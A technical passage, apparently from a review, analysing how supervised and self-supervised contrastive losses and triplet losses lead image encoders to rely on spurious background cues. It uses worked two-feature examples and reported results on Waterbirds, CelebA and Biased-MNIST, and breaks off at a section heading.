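Let $a$ be the contribution of the bird's shape to the output for a waterbird on water, and $c$ the contribution of the background. On land, the background contributes $-c$ instead. Noise has to supply whatever is missing: $1-a-c$ for each of the $M$ majority images and $1-a+c$ for each of the $N$ minority images. The sum of squared weights is

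$$100a^2+c^2+M(1-a-c)^2+N(1-a+c)^2,$$

where the factor of 100 arises because a feature of strength 0.1 needs a weight of $10a$. New images have new noise, so for them only $a$ and $c$ count. Minimizing the sum gives these values:

| Training images | Minority images | Shape, $a$ | Background, $c$ | New waterbird on water | New waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.92 | −0.37 |
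| 4,800 | 240 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Every training image gets exactly the right output in both cases. With ten exceptions, the smallest weights come from relying mainly on the background and memorizing the exceptions, so new waterbirds on land end up on the landbirds' side. With 240 exceptions, memorizing them would take larger weights than using the bird's shape, so the encoder relies on shape. The strengths are invented, so the number of exceptions at which the encoder switches does not apply to real datasets. But the example shows that an encoder can reach perfect collapse on the training set while relying on the cue, and that the number of minority examples matters as well as their share.

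Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, raise a separate objection that Xue and colleagues' analysis is specific to the spectral loss, which is rarely used in practice. The CIFAR-100 experiment partly answers this objection because it used SupCon itself, but it shows only the rise and fall of subclass features and does not extend the proofs to SupCon.

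### Feature suppression when positives are copies

Self-supervised contrastive learning uses no class labels. The positive is another altered copy of the anchor's own image, and all other images serve as negatives. Examples include SimCLR, which takes its negatives from the current batch, and MoCo, which keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. If cropping and recolouring leave the background recognizable, both copies of a mallard photo show the same lake, and an encoder can match them by the lake alone.

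This is an instance of feature suppression, in which a network lowers the loss using an easy feature and fails to learn a harder, useful one. Colour is the standard example, since two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) found in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* that without altering the colours during training, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.9% to 45.7%, and MoCo's from 71.1% to 60.4%.

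Li and colleagues' most extreme case combines a handwritten digit with a randomly chosen photograph of an object as the background. They trained four self-supervised methods on these images, froze the encoders and trained linear heads on top. The heads classified the background object correctly 35% to 49% of the time, but the digit only 15% to 16% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained with digit labels reached 96.1%, so the digits were easy to read and the self-supervised encoders had largely discarded them. When the whole encoder was then trained with digit labels, accuracy rose to over 92% for all four methods, so later supervised training can restore the discarded feature if it changes the encoder and not just the head.

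Li and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. An embedding with few dimensions cannot hold everything about an image, so even the best one discards some features. Adding dimensions filled with zeros changes none of the similarities, and so leaves the loss the same. The low-dimensional optimum therefore still has zero gradient in the larger space. The lowest achievable loss also hardly improves beyond about 200 dimensions, so leaving that point would barely lower the loss. The paper calls these points local minima, but its proof also allows them to be saddle points, which training can leave in some directions. The experiment is still consistent with the argument, since digit accuracy stayed at about 16% when they enlarged SimCLR's embedding from 512 to 1,024 dimensions.

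Xue and colleagues found that larger embeddings help in some cases. They added random bits to CIFAR-100 images as an extra channel, the same for both copies of an image, so that an encoder could match copies by the bits alone. Accuracy on the 20 broad classes was 23.5% with a very narrow network and rose to 57.4% with a network and embedding 32 times as wide.

The theory accounts for both results. In a small embedding, the minimum-norm solution keeps the features that vary most between examples, which may not include the class feature. Adding dimensions solves that problem, but it doesn't help when nearly every image has its own irrelevant feature and the alterations disturb the class feature more than the irrelevant one. The digits on photographs are close to the second case, because each background is distinctive and survives the alterations.

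The remedy that Li and colleagues propose is to make the embedding retain enough information to reconstruct the image. They hide patches of the input and have a second network, the decoder $D$, fill them in from the embedding. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}+10\,\lVert D(E(M(x)))-x\rVert,$$

where $M(x)$ is the image with patches missing and $E$ is the encoder. An encoder that discards the digit can't restore the patches that contained it. Digit accuracy rose to 88.3%, while background accuracy stayed about the same, at 46.5%. On photographs of faces, the method raised accuracy for gender from about 78% to 87% and for age from about 44% to 50%. This corrects suppression by keeping more features, cues included, so the head could still rely on the background.

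Changing the copies can remove the cue more directly. The 2026 paper *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* uses versions of an image with randomized, generated backgrounds as positives, so the background no longer helps to match them. The full method reached 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. With the same generated images and Group DRO but no contrastive stage, it reached 89.6%. The contrastive loss therefore adds about three points, but most of the performance doesn't depend on it.

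### Does a lower loss mean better features?

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, showed that an encoder can suppress a feature even when it minimizes the contrastive loss. In their terms, an encoder suppresses a feature if changing the feature's value leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged, and distinguishes it if different values produce embeddings that never overlap. They proved that, for any feature, one encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it both minimize the InfoNCE loss, assuming unlimited negatives and features spread evenly over their possible values.

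The loss only requires that copies of the same image lie together and that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. If colour varies evenly enough, an encoder that represents only colour meets both requirements, as does one that represents only shape.

A lower loss can even go with worse representations of some features. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied independently in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, and shape and texture worse. On photographs overlaid with copies of a digit, a lower loss went with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the photographed object. Li and colleagues had used similar images and found that the object suppressed the digit. The results may differ because repeating the digit made it visible in almost every crop. Which feature is easy to learn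 depends on the images and on how training alters them.

Robinson and colleagues then made the comparisons harder, either by lowering the temperature or by choosing negatives more similar to the anchor. The encoders represented shape and texture better, but colour worse. To explain this, they proved that in an idealized case the best encoder suppresses any feature shared by the anchor, the positive and all the negatives, because that feature doesn't help to tell the positive from the negatives. Suppressing the shared feature is what a remedy for spurious correlations should do if that feature is the lake behind a mallard, but in encoders meant for many tasks, harder comparisons only exchange one suppressed feature for another.

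### Implicit feature modification

To avoid that exchange, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It makes each comparison harder by changing the embeddings, not the images. For a given anchor, it finds the small shifts of the positive and the negatives that raise the loss most. The gradient shows that these shifts all lie along the anchor's own vector: the positive moves away from the anchor and the negatives move towards it. If each shift has length $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

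$$-\log\frac{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s_p-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{(s_j+\varepsilon)/\tau}},$$

where $s_p$ is the positive's similarity to the anchor and $s_j$ that of the $j$-th negative. The encoder trains on the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The intended effect is that the features it currently uses no longer suffice to pass the harder comparison, so it has to learn others, while the ordinary loss preserves what it already has.

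Dividing the fraction through by its numerator gives

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_j e^{(s_j-s_p+2\varepsilon)/\tau}\Bigr).$$

This is InfoNCE with a margin of $2\varepsilon$, and it has the same form, up to a constant, as the margin loss that Barbano and colleagues derived for supervised training. Computing it takes no extra passes through the network. The formula does not distinguish spurious features from others. The margin requires a clearer separation, but only experiments can show whether a new feature provides it.

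On the images with independent colours, shapes and textures, the method improved the representation of all three features at all three temperatures tested. Gains on ordinary tasks were smaller. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, the embeddings explained 0.615 of the variation in a standard breathing measure, up from 0.566. Robinson and colleagues didn't test worst-group accuracy on data with a cue tied to the label, so these results are evidence that the method reduces feature suppression in general, but they don't show whether it reduces reliance on spurious correlations.

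### Spreading the embedding over more directions

More recent work looks for signs of suppression in the embeddings as a whole. The eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix measure how much the embeddings vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, the embeddings lie almost on a line. Effective rank summarizes the eigenvalues as a single number, roughly the number of directions in use. With the usual formula, embeddings that vary equally along four directions have an effective rank of 4. If 97% of the variation is along one direction and 1% is along each of the other three, the effective rank is about 1.2.

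*Self supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization* (Park, 2024) found that spurious correlations lower the effective rank of embeddings. Making the embedding's components more correlated lowered the rank further and quickly reduced accuracy on examples that break the spurious correlation. *Spectral Dynamics of Contrastive Learning with Spurious Features* (Ghanooni, Wagner and colleagues) tracked the eigenvalues during training and found that spurious features tend to dominate the largest ones early on.

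*Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization* (Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a penalty that pushes the eigenvalues towards equality, so that no single direction can account for most of the variation. The penalty needs neither class nor group labels. Ghanooni and colleagues report consistent gains in robustness and in transfer to other tasks, both for SimCLR and for SimSiam, which compares copies without using negatives.

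Equal eigenvalues let the embedding encode harder features, but the spurious cue can still occupy a separate direction. The penalty also conflicts with SupCon's ideal arrangement, in which each of the $C$ classes collapses to one vertex of a simplex. The simplex spans only $C-1$ dimensions, so with two classes the embedding lies on a line. Low rank is a warning sign in self-supervised training, where the embedding should retain many features, but in supervised training it may just reflect the class collapse that the loss is designed to produce.

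### Combining the supervised and self-supervised losses

A joint loss adds a self-supervised term to the supervised one:

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}+(1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-supervised}}.$$

Xue and colleagues proved that, in their linear model, combining the supervised and self-supervised contrastive losses can preserve features that each loss alone discards. For the feature strengths they chose, the minimum-norm solution of the supervised loss drops the subclass feature, and that of the self-supervised loss drops the class feature. The minimum-norm solution of the joint loss keeps both.

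Every positive pair in both the supervised and self-supervised terms shares the class feature, so that feature takes priority even when it is weak. Only copies of the same image reliably share the subclass feature, which the self-supervised term rewards keeping. The embedding keeps it if enough dimensions remain after encoding stronger irrelevant features.

Their experiments agree with this. With $\beta=0.8$, accuracy on the 100 finer labels of CIFAR-100 was 41.4%, against 26.1% for the supervised loss alone. With random bits added to the images, all three losses can be compared:

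| Loss | Accuracy on 20 broad classes | Accuracy on 100 finer labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.1% | 28.1% |
| Self-supervised | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Joint, $\beta=0.8$ | 63.9% | 35.7% |

How large does the self-supervised term have to be? An earlier proposal, *Perfectly Balanced* (2022), combined SupCon with a term that takes its negatives only from the anchor's own class. Lee and colleagues point out that its analysis of the combined loss covers only two or three classes. They also show that the added term, on its own, can have a minimum at which examples of different classes are closer together than examples of the same class. They recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead, and derive an exact condition for it. With $C$ classes of $n$ examples each, the best arrangement avoids class collapse if and only if the weight $\alpha$ of the self-supervised term satisfies

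$$\alpha>\frac{Cn-1+E}{n\,(C-1+E)},\qquad E=\exp\Bigl(\frac{C}{(C-1)\,\tau}\Bigr).$$

For two classes of 100 examples, the threshold is 0.01 at a temperature of 0.1 and about 0.25 at a temperature of 1. Even a very small self-supervised term therefore rules out complete collapse at the temperature Khosla and colleagues use. Like Graf and colleagues, Lee and colleagues treat the embeddings as points that can go anywhere, so the condition applies only to the training examples.

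Avoiding complete collapse brought only modest benefits in tests of ResNet-50 encoders trained on 100 ImageNet classes and applied to 11 other classification tasks. Average accuracy was 68.0% with the supervised loss alone, 63.1% with the self-supervised loss alone and 69.1% with the two weighted equally. In distinguishing 200 bird species, the corresponding figures were 36.1%, 30.4% and 38.5%.

None of these experiments used a cue tied to the label, and with such a cue the two terms of the joint loss no longer have separate roles. For a feature that takes the values 1 and −1, the average product of its values in the two members of a positive pair measures how often they agree. For the class feature, this average is 1 in both terms. For a background unrelated to the label, it is 0 in the supervised term. When 95% of backgrounds match the label, as in Waterbirds, it rises to 0.81, because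 about 90% of same-class pairs share a background and 10% don't. In the self-supervised term, the background's average is 1 if the alterations leave the background intact. With $\beta=0.8$, its weighted average is then about 0.85, compared with 1 for the class feature and 0.2 for a subclass feature such as fluffiness. Both terms thus encourage the encoder to keep the background, and much of the variation within classes that the self-supervised term preserves could be the difference between water and land.

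## What happens when the spurious cue is in both positives and negatives?

A triplet loss compares two distances, so a cue affects it only when the cue changes those distances by different amounts. If the positive and the negative both share the anchor's background, or if neither does, the background adds the same amount to both distances and cancels out. An invented example with only two features lets us calculate how often this happens and how it affects the embedding. The example illustrates what the losses reward, but it doesn't show how deep networks behave, since they have to learn their features from pixels and can also memorize images.

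### Four types of triplet

Let the class $c$ be 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let the cue $s$ be 1 for water and −1 for land. The encoder can already read both features and only has to decide how much weight to give each:

$$f(x)=(w_c\,c,\; w_s\,s).$$

A difference in class adds $4w_c^2$ to the squared distance between two images, and a difference in background adds $4w_s^2$. An anchor image of a mallard on a lake can form four types of triplet. The last column gives their frequencies when two equally large classes each have a 95% correlation and sampling is random within each class.

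| Who shares the anchor's cue? | Positive | Negative | $d(a,p)-d(a,n)$ | Share of triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the positive | Pelican on a lake | Sparrow in a forest | $-4w_c^2-4w_s^2$ | 85.75% |
| Both | Pelican on a lake | Sparrow on a lake | $-4w_c^2$ | 4.75% |
| Neither | Gull in a forest | Sparrow in a forest | $-4w_c^2$ | 4.75% |
| Only the negative | Gull in a forest | Sparrow on a lake | $-4w_c^2+4w_s^2$ | 4.75% |

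The loss is zero when the difference in the fourth column is at most $-m$, where $m$ is the margin. When only the positive shares the cue, either weight alone can make the difference this low. For example, an encoder with $w_c=0$, which ignores the bird, has zero loss if $4w_s^2$ is at least $m$.

The two middle rows do not contain $w_s$, so only $w_c$ can lower the loss on these triplets. They train the encoder to represent the bird but do not penalize it for representing the background. Only the last type of triplet penalizes the background cue, and Zhang and colleagues designed Correct-N-Contrast to sample only that type.

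### The net reward for the cue

The frequencies follow from the correlation $\rho$, here 0.95. For a majority anchor, the positive shares the cue with probability $\rho$ and the negative with probability $1-\rho$. For a minority anchor it is the other way round. Averaging over both kinds of anchor gives

$$\rho^3+(1-\rho)^3=1-3\rho(1-\rho)$$

for triplets in which only the positive shares the cue, and $\rho(1-\rho)$ for each of the other three types. The sizes of the classes don't matter if both have the same correlation, so the shares also hold for Waterbirds, with its three landbirds to every waterbird.

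Triplets that penalize reliance on the cue make up 90.25% of a minority anchor's triplets but only 0.25% of a majority anchor's. As a result, minority anchors account for 95% of these penalizing triplets, even though they are only 5% of all anchors.

Subtracting the share of triplets that penalize the cue from the share that reward it gives the net reward:

$$1-3\rho(1-\rho)-\rho(1-\rho)=(2\rho-1)^2=0.81.$$

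While all triplets still have a loss above zero, increasing $w_s^2$ therefore lowers the average loss 81% as fast as increasing $w_c^2$ by the same amount. A spurious cue that is even moderately easier to learn than a bird's shape will lower the loss faster. The net reward would be 0.36 at a correlation of 80%. At 99.5%, the correlation in Zhang and colleagues' Colored MNIST, it would be 0.98 if there were only two classes.

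At 50%, where background and class are unrelated, the net reward is zero. This is probably closer to the setting for which Schroff and colleagues designed their version of the loss. They had to distinguish about eight million people in images cropped tightly around the face, and hardly any spurious cue could predict identity among so many people.

Suppose that both weights start near zero, the margin is 0.2, and the encoder learns the cue first. When $4w_s^2$ reaches 0.2, the average loss has fallen from 0.2 to 0.038, even though the encoder has not used the bird. The 85.75% of triplets that rewarded the cue now have zero loss and no longer affect training. All the remaining triplets reward the class feature, and a third of them also penalize the cue.

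In the two-feature example, continued training would therefore correct the mistake. A deep network could instead memorize the few minority anchors that produce most of the remaining loss. *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) makes a related argument about training without labels: under random sampling, majority examples dominate the loss, and there are too few minority examples to correct the encoder.

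### Zero loss with the cue still in the embedding

To find how much of the cue can remain once the loss is zero, suppose now that embeddings have length 1, as in FaceNet, so $w_c^2+w_s^2=1$. Then $w_s^2$ is the share of the squared length due to the cue.

If all three images share the cue, the loss is zero when $4w_c^2\ge 0.2$, so the class feature needs only 5% of the squared length and the cue can take up to 95%. A penalizing triplet has the stricter requirement $4w_c^2-4w_s^2\ge 0.2$, which still leaves up to 47.5% for the cue. No other type of triplet is stricter, so an encoder can use 47.5% of the squared length for the cue and have zero loss on every possible triplet.

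This does not contradict the theorem of Robinson and colleagues, which concerns InfoNCE, a loss with no cut-off at a margin. They show that the best encoder under InfoNCE suppresses any feature shared by the anchor, the positive and all the negatives. Embedding length used for a shared cue does nothing to separate the negative from the anchor, so moving that length to the class feature always lowers the loss.

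The gain from reducing the cue's share soon becomes tiny, though. With one negative and a temperature of 0.1, the InfoNCE loss in this example is 0.31 when the cue has 95% of the squared length, 0.018 when it has 80%, and 0.00005 when it has 50%. An encoder could therefore keep much of the cue and still have a loss close to the minimum.

A cue left in the embedding does harm only if the head uses it. Suppose that each coordinate of the embedding also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the head is fitted by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for linear classifiers, on data with a 95% correlation between the cue and the label. The head's accuracy on new images would be as follows.

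| Squared length on the cue | Majority images | Minority images | Average | Head that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 97.5% | 68.9% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 97.5% | 5.4% | 92.9% | 67.3% |

In both rows, the trained head does better on average than a head that ignores the cue, but much worse on minority images. At 47.5%, the loss of accuracy on minority images depends on the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.2, that accuracy would be 99.6%, because the class feature alone would be reliable enough. At 95%, less noise barely helps, and accuracy on minority images would be only 2.8%.

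### The same example with SupCon

SupCon has no margin, so its loss can't reach zero and stop training the encoder. An example batch has 40 images, with 19 majority images and one minority image per class, a temperature of 0.1 and, for simplicity, no altered copies. One encoder represents only the class and puts waterbirds and landbirds at opposite ends of the sphere, while another represents only the cue and separates water from land backgrounds in the same way.

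| Anchors | Number | Loss, class only | Loss, cue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 38 | 2.94 | 4.00 |
| Minority | 2 | 2.94 | 22.94 |
| Average | | 2.94 | 4.94 |

With the class-only encoder, each anchor's 19 positives lie at the same point as the anchor and are equally similar to it, so the loss is $\log 19=2.94$. With the cue-only encoder, a majority anchor has 18 positives at its own point and one at the opposite end, which adds $20/19$, or about 1.05, to that loss. A minority anchor has all its positives at the opposite end and 19 negatives at its own point, which adds 20. The two minority anchors account for half of the difference in total loss between the encoders, and the 38 majority anchors account for the other half.

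Without the two minority images, the gap disappears. Class and cue then coincide, so the loss doesn't favor either. This is common in small batches. At a 95% correlation, 13% of random batches of 40 images contain no minority images, and at 99.5%, 82% contain none.

A gap of 2 strongly deters an encoder from placing water and land at opposite ends. Doing so is worse than learning nothing, since an encoder that gives all 40 images the same embedding has a loss of $\log 39=3.66$. But if an encoder separates the backgrounds less, so that the similarity between the water point and the land point is 0.78 instead of −1, the loss is 3.27. This encoder achieves 54% of the class-only encoder's improvement over learning nothing, again without using the bird.

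Early in training, SupCon also behaves much like the triplet loss. When all the embeddings are still close together, separating them by background lowers the loss about 80% as fast as separating them by class. Once the similarity between the two backgrounds falls below 0.78, the loss starts to push them back together, so SupCon encourages reliance on the cue only up to that point.

SupCon penalizes an encoder that uses both features more than the triplet loss does. Putting 47.5% of the embedding's squared length on the cue adds nothing to the triplet loss, but it makes the SupCon loss 3.38 instead of 2.94. With 10% on the cue, the SupCon loss is 3.00, so SupCon penalizes a small remaining use of the cue only slightly.

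Nearly all of this extra loss comes from pairing each majority anchor with its one cross-cue positive. As Nadir and colleagues point out, SupCon gives that positive no more weight than any of the other eighteen.

### Bias as an ordering of distances

Barbano and colleagues define bias by the order in which other images lie around an anchor. Let $d^{+}$ be the distance to a positive and $d^{-}$ the distance to a negative, with a subscript for whether the image shares the anchor's cue. An embedding is biased if

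$$d^{+}_{\text{same}} < d^{+}_{\text{cross}} \le d^{-}_{\text{same}}-\epsilon < d^{-}_{\text{cross}}-\epsilon.$$

The images closest to a mallard on a lake are waterbirds on water, followed by waterbirds on land, landbirds on water, and landbirds on land. Every positive is closer than every negative by at least the margin $\epsilon$, so the margin condition holds. Yet the distances still reveal the background, because within each class the images that share the mallard's background are closer to it.

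In the two-feature example, the four distances are 0, $4w_s^2$, $4w_c^2$ and 4. With a margin of 0.2, the ordering holds for every cue share above zero and up to 47.5%. All encoders in this range have zero triplet loss and are biased under this definition.

Barbano and colleagues call this the worst case when it holds for all the images around an anchor, and say that a weaker cue may produce only a partial ordering. Classification is worse off if the cue takes up more than half of the squared length. The two middle distances then change places, and a landbird on water is closer to the mallard than a waterbird on land is. The margin condition fails for these images, so the loss at least penalizes this ordering.

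Barbano and colleagues conjectured that SupCon neglects positives whose spurious cue differs from the anchor's. To test this, they recorded similarities during training on Biased-MNIST, with the colour matching the digit in 99.9% of images. They compared a variant of SupCon with their own loss, which doesn't require all positives to be equally similar to the anchor.

With the SupCon variant, most same-cue positives had a similarity close to 1, while cross-cue positives were concentrated around 0. In the ideal arrangement of ten classes, two images of different classes have a similarity of −0.11, so the network placed a digit on an unusual background almost as if it belonged to another class. With Barbano and colleagues' loss, the similarities were more spread out, and accuracy on images with random colours was 33.2%, compared with 24.4% for the SupCon variant.

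The measurements fit the conjecture, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that cross-cue pairs stayed apart because the network rarely trained on them, whether or not they were harder to align. At 99.9%, only about one same-class pair in 500 differs in colour, and about 77% of the batches of 256 images that Barbano and colleagues used would contain no minority image. Separating the two explanations would require holding the number of cross-cue pairs fixed while varying how easy the cue is to learn.

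### Can hard-example mining find the right triplets?

Random sampling produces few penalizing triplets, but batch-hard mining favours them as soon as the encoder gives the background any weight. In the batch of 40 images above, batch-hard mining would give all 40 anchors a penalizing triplet, compared with about one in twenty under random sampling.

That batch was convenient, because it had a minority image in each class. With random batches, the result depends on how many images of each class they contain:

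| Images per class in the batch | Anchors with a penalizing triplet |
|---|---|
| 4 | 7.5% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 64 | 93% |

Hermans and colleagues used four images per class to recognize people. With so few images, batch-hard mining improves only slightly on the 4.75% from random sampling, and for about two thirds of the anchors, even the hardest available triplet rewards reliance on the cue.

Other mining rules can make the problem worse. In the two-feature example, if the cue accounts for more than half of the squared length, the sparrow on the lake is closer to the mallard than the gull in the forest is, so semi-hard mining discards this triplet. When the cue's share is between 50% and 95%, no triplet qualifies as semi-hard. Unless the training code falls back on other triplets, training stops and the cue remains.

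Xuan and colleagues noticed something similar in real networks trained on photographs of birds and cars. The negatives selected by semi-hard mining still looked rather random. They suggest that some pairs were by chance very similar at the start and therefore never entered training. With their own loss, which pushes such negatives away without pulling on the positive, the selected negatives were hard even for people to distinguish.

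The benefit varied widely between datasets. For bird photographs, the share of searches whose first result was the right species rose from 56.7% to 57.7%. For hotel rooms, where far more triplets stay hard throughout training, the share whose first result was the right hotel rose from 18.8% to 29.2%. Neither dataset had a cue that correlated with the label in training but not in the test set, so the experiment supports mining very hard negatives but did not test whether doing so remedies spurious correlations.

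Easy-positive mining normally picks a positive with the same cue as the anchor, so combining it with the closest negative produces triplets in which all three images share the cue. Such triplets allow 95% of the embedding's squared length to encode the background.

SupCon automatically gives hard examples more weight, but it can only reweight the images in the batch, so it is limited by the same shortage as batch-hard mining. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, harder negatives shifted encoders towards shape and away from colour, which a linear head could decode even from an untrained encoder. However, colour and shape were independent in their images, so images with the same colour and a different shape were plentiful. In a dataset with a spurious cue, the equivalent images, which share the cue but differ in class, are scarce.

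Mining also does not reliably separate minority images from mislabelled ones. If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in Waterbirds were mislabelled as waterbirds, there would be 35 false waterbirds on land besides the 56 real ones, and batch-hard mining would select both.

### Does augmentation remove the cue?

Augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring of images during training, can make the cue unreliable if it scrambles the cue between the two copies of an image. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) explains that networks learn to ignore features scrambled in this way and learn from those that resist augmentation. With cropping and resizing alone, the network learned a dense mixture of colour features. Distorting the colours removed some of these features, and the network learned edges and shapes much better.

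The alteration therefore has to act on the cue itself. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) gives an example from ordinary supervised training. The researchers added an artificial feature to photographs of cats and dogs, at a position that depended weakly on the class. Randomly moving the feature improved test accuracy, even when the shifted positions for cats and dogs still didn't overlap. Random cropping could help more, because it also shifted other, useful features. Cropping suits this cue because it changes position, but it usually wouldn't remove a background cue such as water, since a crop of a lake usually still shows water.

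Cropping can also hide the bird. Suppose augmentation leaves the background intact but makes the class feature unreadable in a fraction $r$ of the copies, so that the encoder receives a random value instead. The triplet loss's reward for the class feature then falls from 1 to $(1-r)^2$. At $r=0.1$ this is 0.81, the same as the cue's net reward. At higher $r$, the background has the larger reward, even though all the class labels are correct. Replacing the background with a random one in half of the copies would cut the cue's net reward from 0.81 to 0.20.

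Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, tried to measure whether augmentation blurs the class feature or the spurious feature more. They trained a classifier to tell two groups apart, tested it on augmented images, and took its error rate as a sign of how often augmentation makes one group look like the other. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% for groups with different birds on the same background and 11.2% for groups with the same kind of bird on different backgrounds. The corresponding rates were 10.4% and 3.7% on CelebA, and 31.6% and 8.3% on coloured digits.

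These error rates probably overstate the effect of augmentation, because waterbirds and landbirds are already harder to tell apart than water and land in unaltered photographs, and the comparison doesn't subtract that difference. It does show that the cue is easier to detect than the class feature in the augmented images a contrastive loss receives.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tried changing the group balance by resampling the training data in three ways. They trained SimSiam, which uses only copies of the same image as positives, on the resampled data. They then trained the head on balanced data, so that low worst-group accuracy could be attributed to the encoder. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 48.3% without resampling, and resampling changed it by between −0.3 and +3.0 points. On a version of CIFAR-10 with an added cue, it was 43.4% without resampling and fell by 8 to 19 points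 with it.

The four types of triplet suggest why resampling did so little there. A positive that is a copy of the anchor has the same background, no matter how many waterbirds on land the dataset contains. Class labels allow positives whose spurious cue differs from the anchor's, so resampling can help more with SupCon and the triplet loss.

However, labels may create their own problem. Deng and Yang (2025) point out in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss* that two different photographs from one class can look more alike than two heavily altered copies of the same photograph. They argue that a supervised loss may then rely on whatever the similar photographs share and neglect what identifies each image. If the photographs show a mallard and a pelican on similar lakes, the shared feature could well be the water.

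## Do the plain losses make classifiers more robust than cross-entropy?

Few studies compare the plain losses with cross-entropy on data with a known spurious cue. In those that do, the plain losses range from no better than cross-entropy to more than ten points better. Even with the larger gains, most of the errors on the hard examples remain.

### SupCon on Waterbirds and CelebA

Zhang and colleagues ran SupCon as a control for their method, Correct-N-Contrast. For each anchor, they randomly drew positives from its class and negatives from the other class, ignoring background and gender. The table compares the result with the paper's ERM and Group DRO results.

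| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| SupCon, pairs chosen by class | 62.3% | 96.8% | 61.5% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 93.9% |

On Waterbirds, SupCon made no difference to worst-group accuracy. The 0.3-point gap between it and ERM is far smaller than SupCon's variation between runs, which was about two points. On CelebA, SupCon raised worst-group accuracy by 13.8 points, well outside the variation between runs, but its average accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Group DRO beat SupCon on both CelebA measures, so worst-group accuracy can improve without such a large drop in average accuracy.

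The contrastive loss may contribute little to the CelebA gain. Correct-N-Contrast minimizes a weighted sum of a contrastive loss and cross-entropy, and the control seems to have kept that sum and changed only the choice of pairs. The cross-entropy term averages over the anchor, its positives and its negatives. If an anchor has about as many negatives as positives, about half of these images show blond hair, compared with about one in seven in CelebA as a whole. A network trained on such batches will predict "blond" more often. That alone would raise accuracy on blond men, the group on which ERM fails, and lower it on the far more numerous people who are not blond.

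On Waterbirds the same shift would help waterbirds on land and hurt landbirds on water. ERM did about equally badly on those two groups in Liu and colleagues' figures, so worst-group accuracy would not improve. Both results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Training with cross-entropy on the same batches would show how much of the gain remains when only the loss changes.

Measurements of the embeddings suggest that SupCon still encoded the cue. Zhang and colleagues estimated mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. On Waterbirds, SupCon's embeddings had a mutual information of 0.48 with the background and only 0.36 with the type of bird. Correct-N-Contrast, which picks pairs by cue as well as class, reduced the background figure to 0.002. On CelebA, SupCon's figures were 0.32 for gender and 0.23 for hair colour. The CelebA comparison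 is weaker evidence because gender divides the photographs more evenly than blond hair does, so its mutual information can be higher.

If the embedding still encodes the background, one could cluster the examples within each class, treat the clusters as groups, and pass them to a method such as Group DRO. Class collapse makes these clusters harder to find. *Perfectly Balanced* modified SupCon to preserve differences within classes and tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs. The modified loss was 6.2 points better than plain SupCon at detecting the groups with low accuracy.

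### Biased-MNIST at four strengths of correlation

Barbano and colleagues varied the strength of the cue in Biased-MNIST, trained on it with ε-SupCon (SupCon with an added margin), and tested on images with random background colours. The second column is calculated from MNIST's 60,000 training images.

| Colour matches digit | Training images with another colour | Cross-entropy | ε-SupCon | Difference |
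|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 60 | 11.8% | 24.4% | +12.6 |
| 99.7% | about 180 | 62.5% | 74.4% | +11.9 |
| 99.5% | about 300 | 79.5% | 84.1% | +4.6 |
| 99% | about 600 | 90.8% | 91.1% | +0.3 |

At 99.9%, cross-entropy is barely above the 10% that guessing by colour would achieve. ε-SupCon doubles that accuracy but still misclassifies three quarters of the images. A network can learn the digits from this training set, since ε-SupCon reached 89.5% when Barbano and colleagues added their FairKL penalty. ε-SupCon's advantage over cross-entropy is still about 12 points at 99.7%, but disappears at 99%, where some 600 exceptions are enough for either loss. Deng and Yang also report a 22.9% gain over the original contrastive losses on this dataset, using a loss with a separate term for the two copies of each image.

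The cross-entropy figures come from an earlier paper by Hong and Yang, so the loss may not be the only difference between the columns. When Barbano and colleagues re-ran one of Hong and Yang's methods, they left out its colour jittering and its oversampling of minority images. Jittering matters a great deal when the cue is a colour. The added margin is a smaller concern, but the table may slightly overstate the plain loss's accuracy because ε-SupCon was at least as accurate as plain SupCon on ordinary image datasets.

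### The triplet loss on skewed clusters

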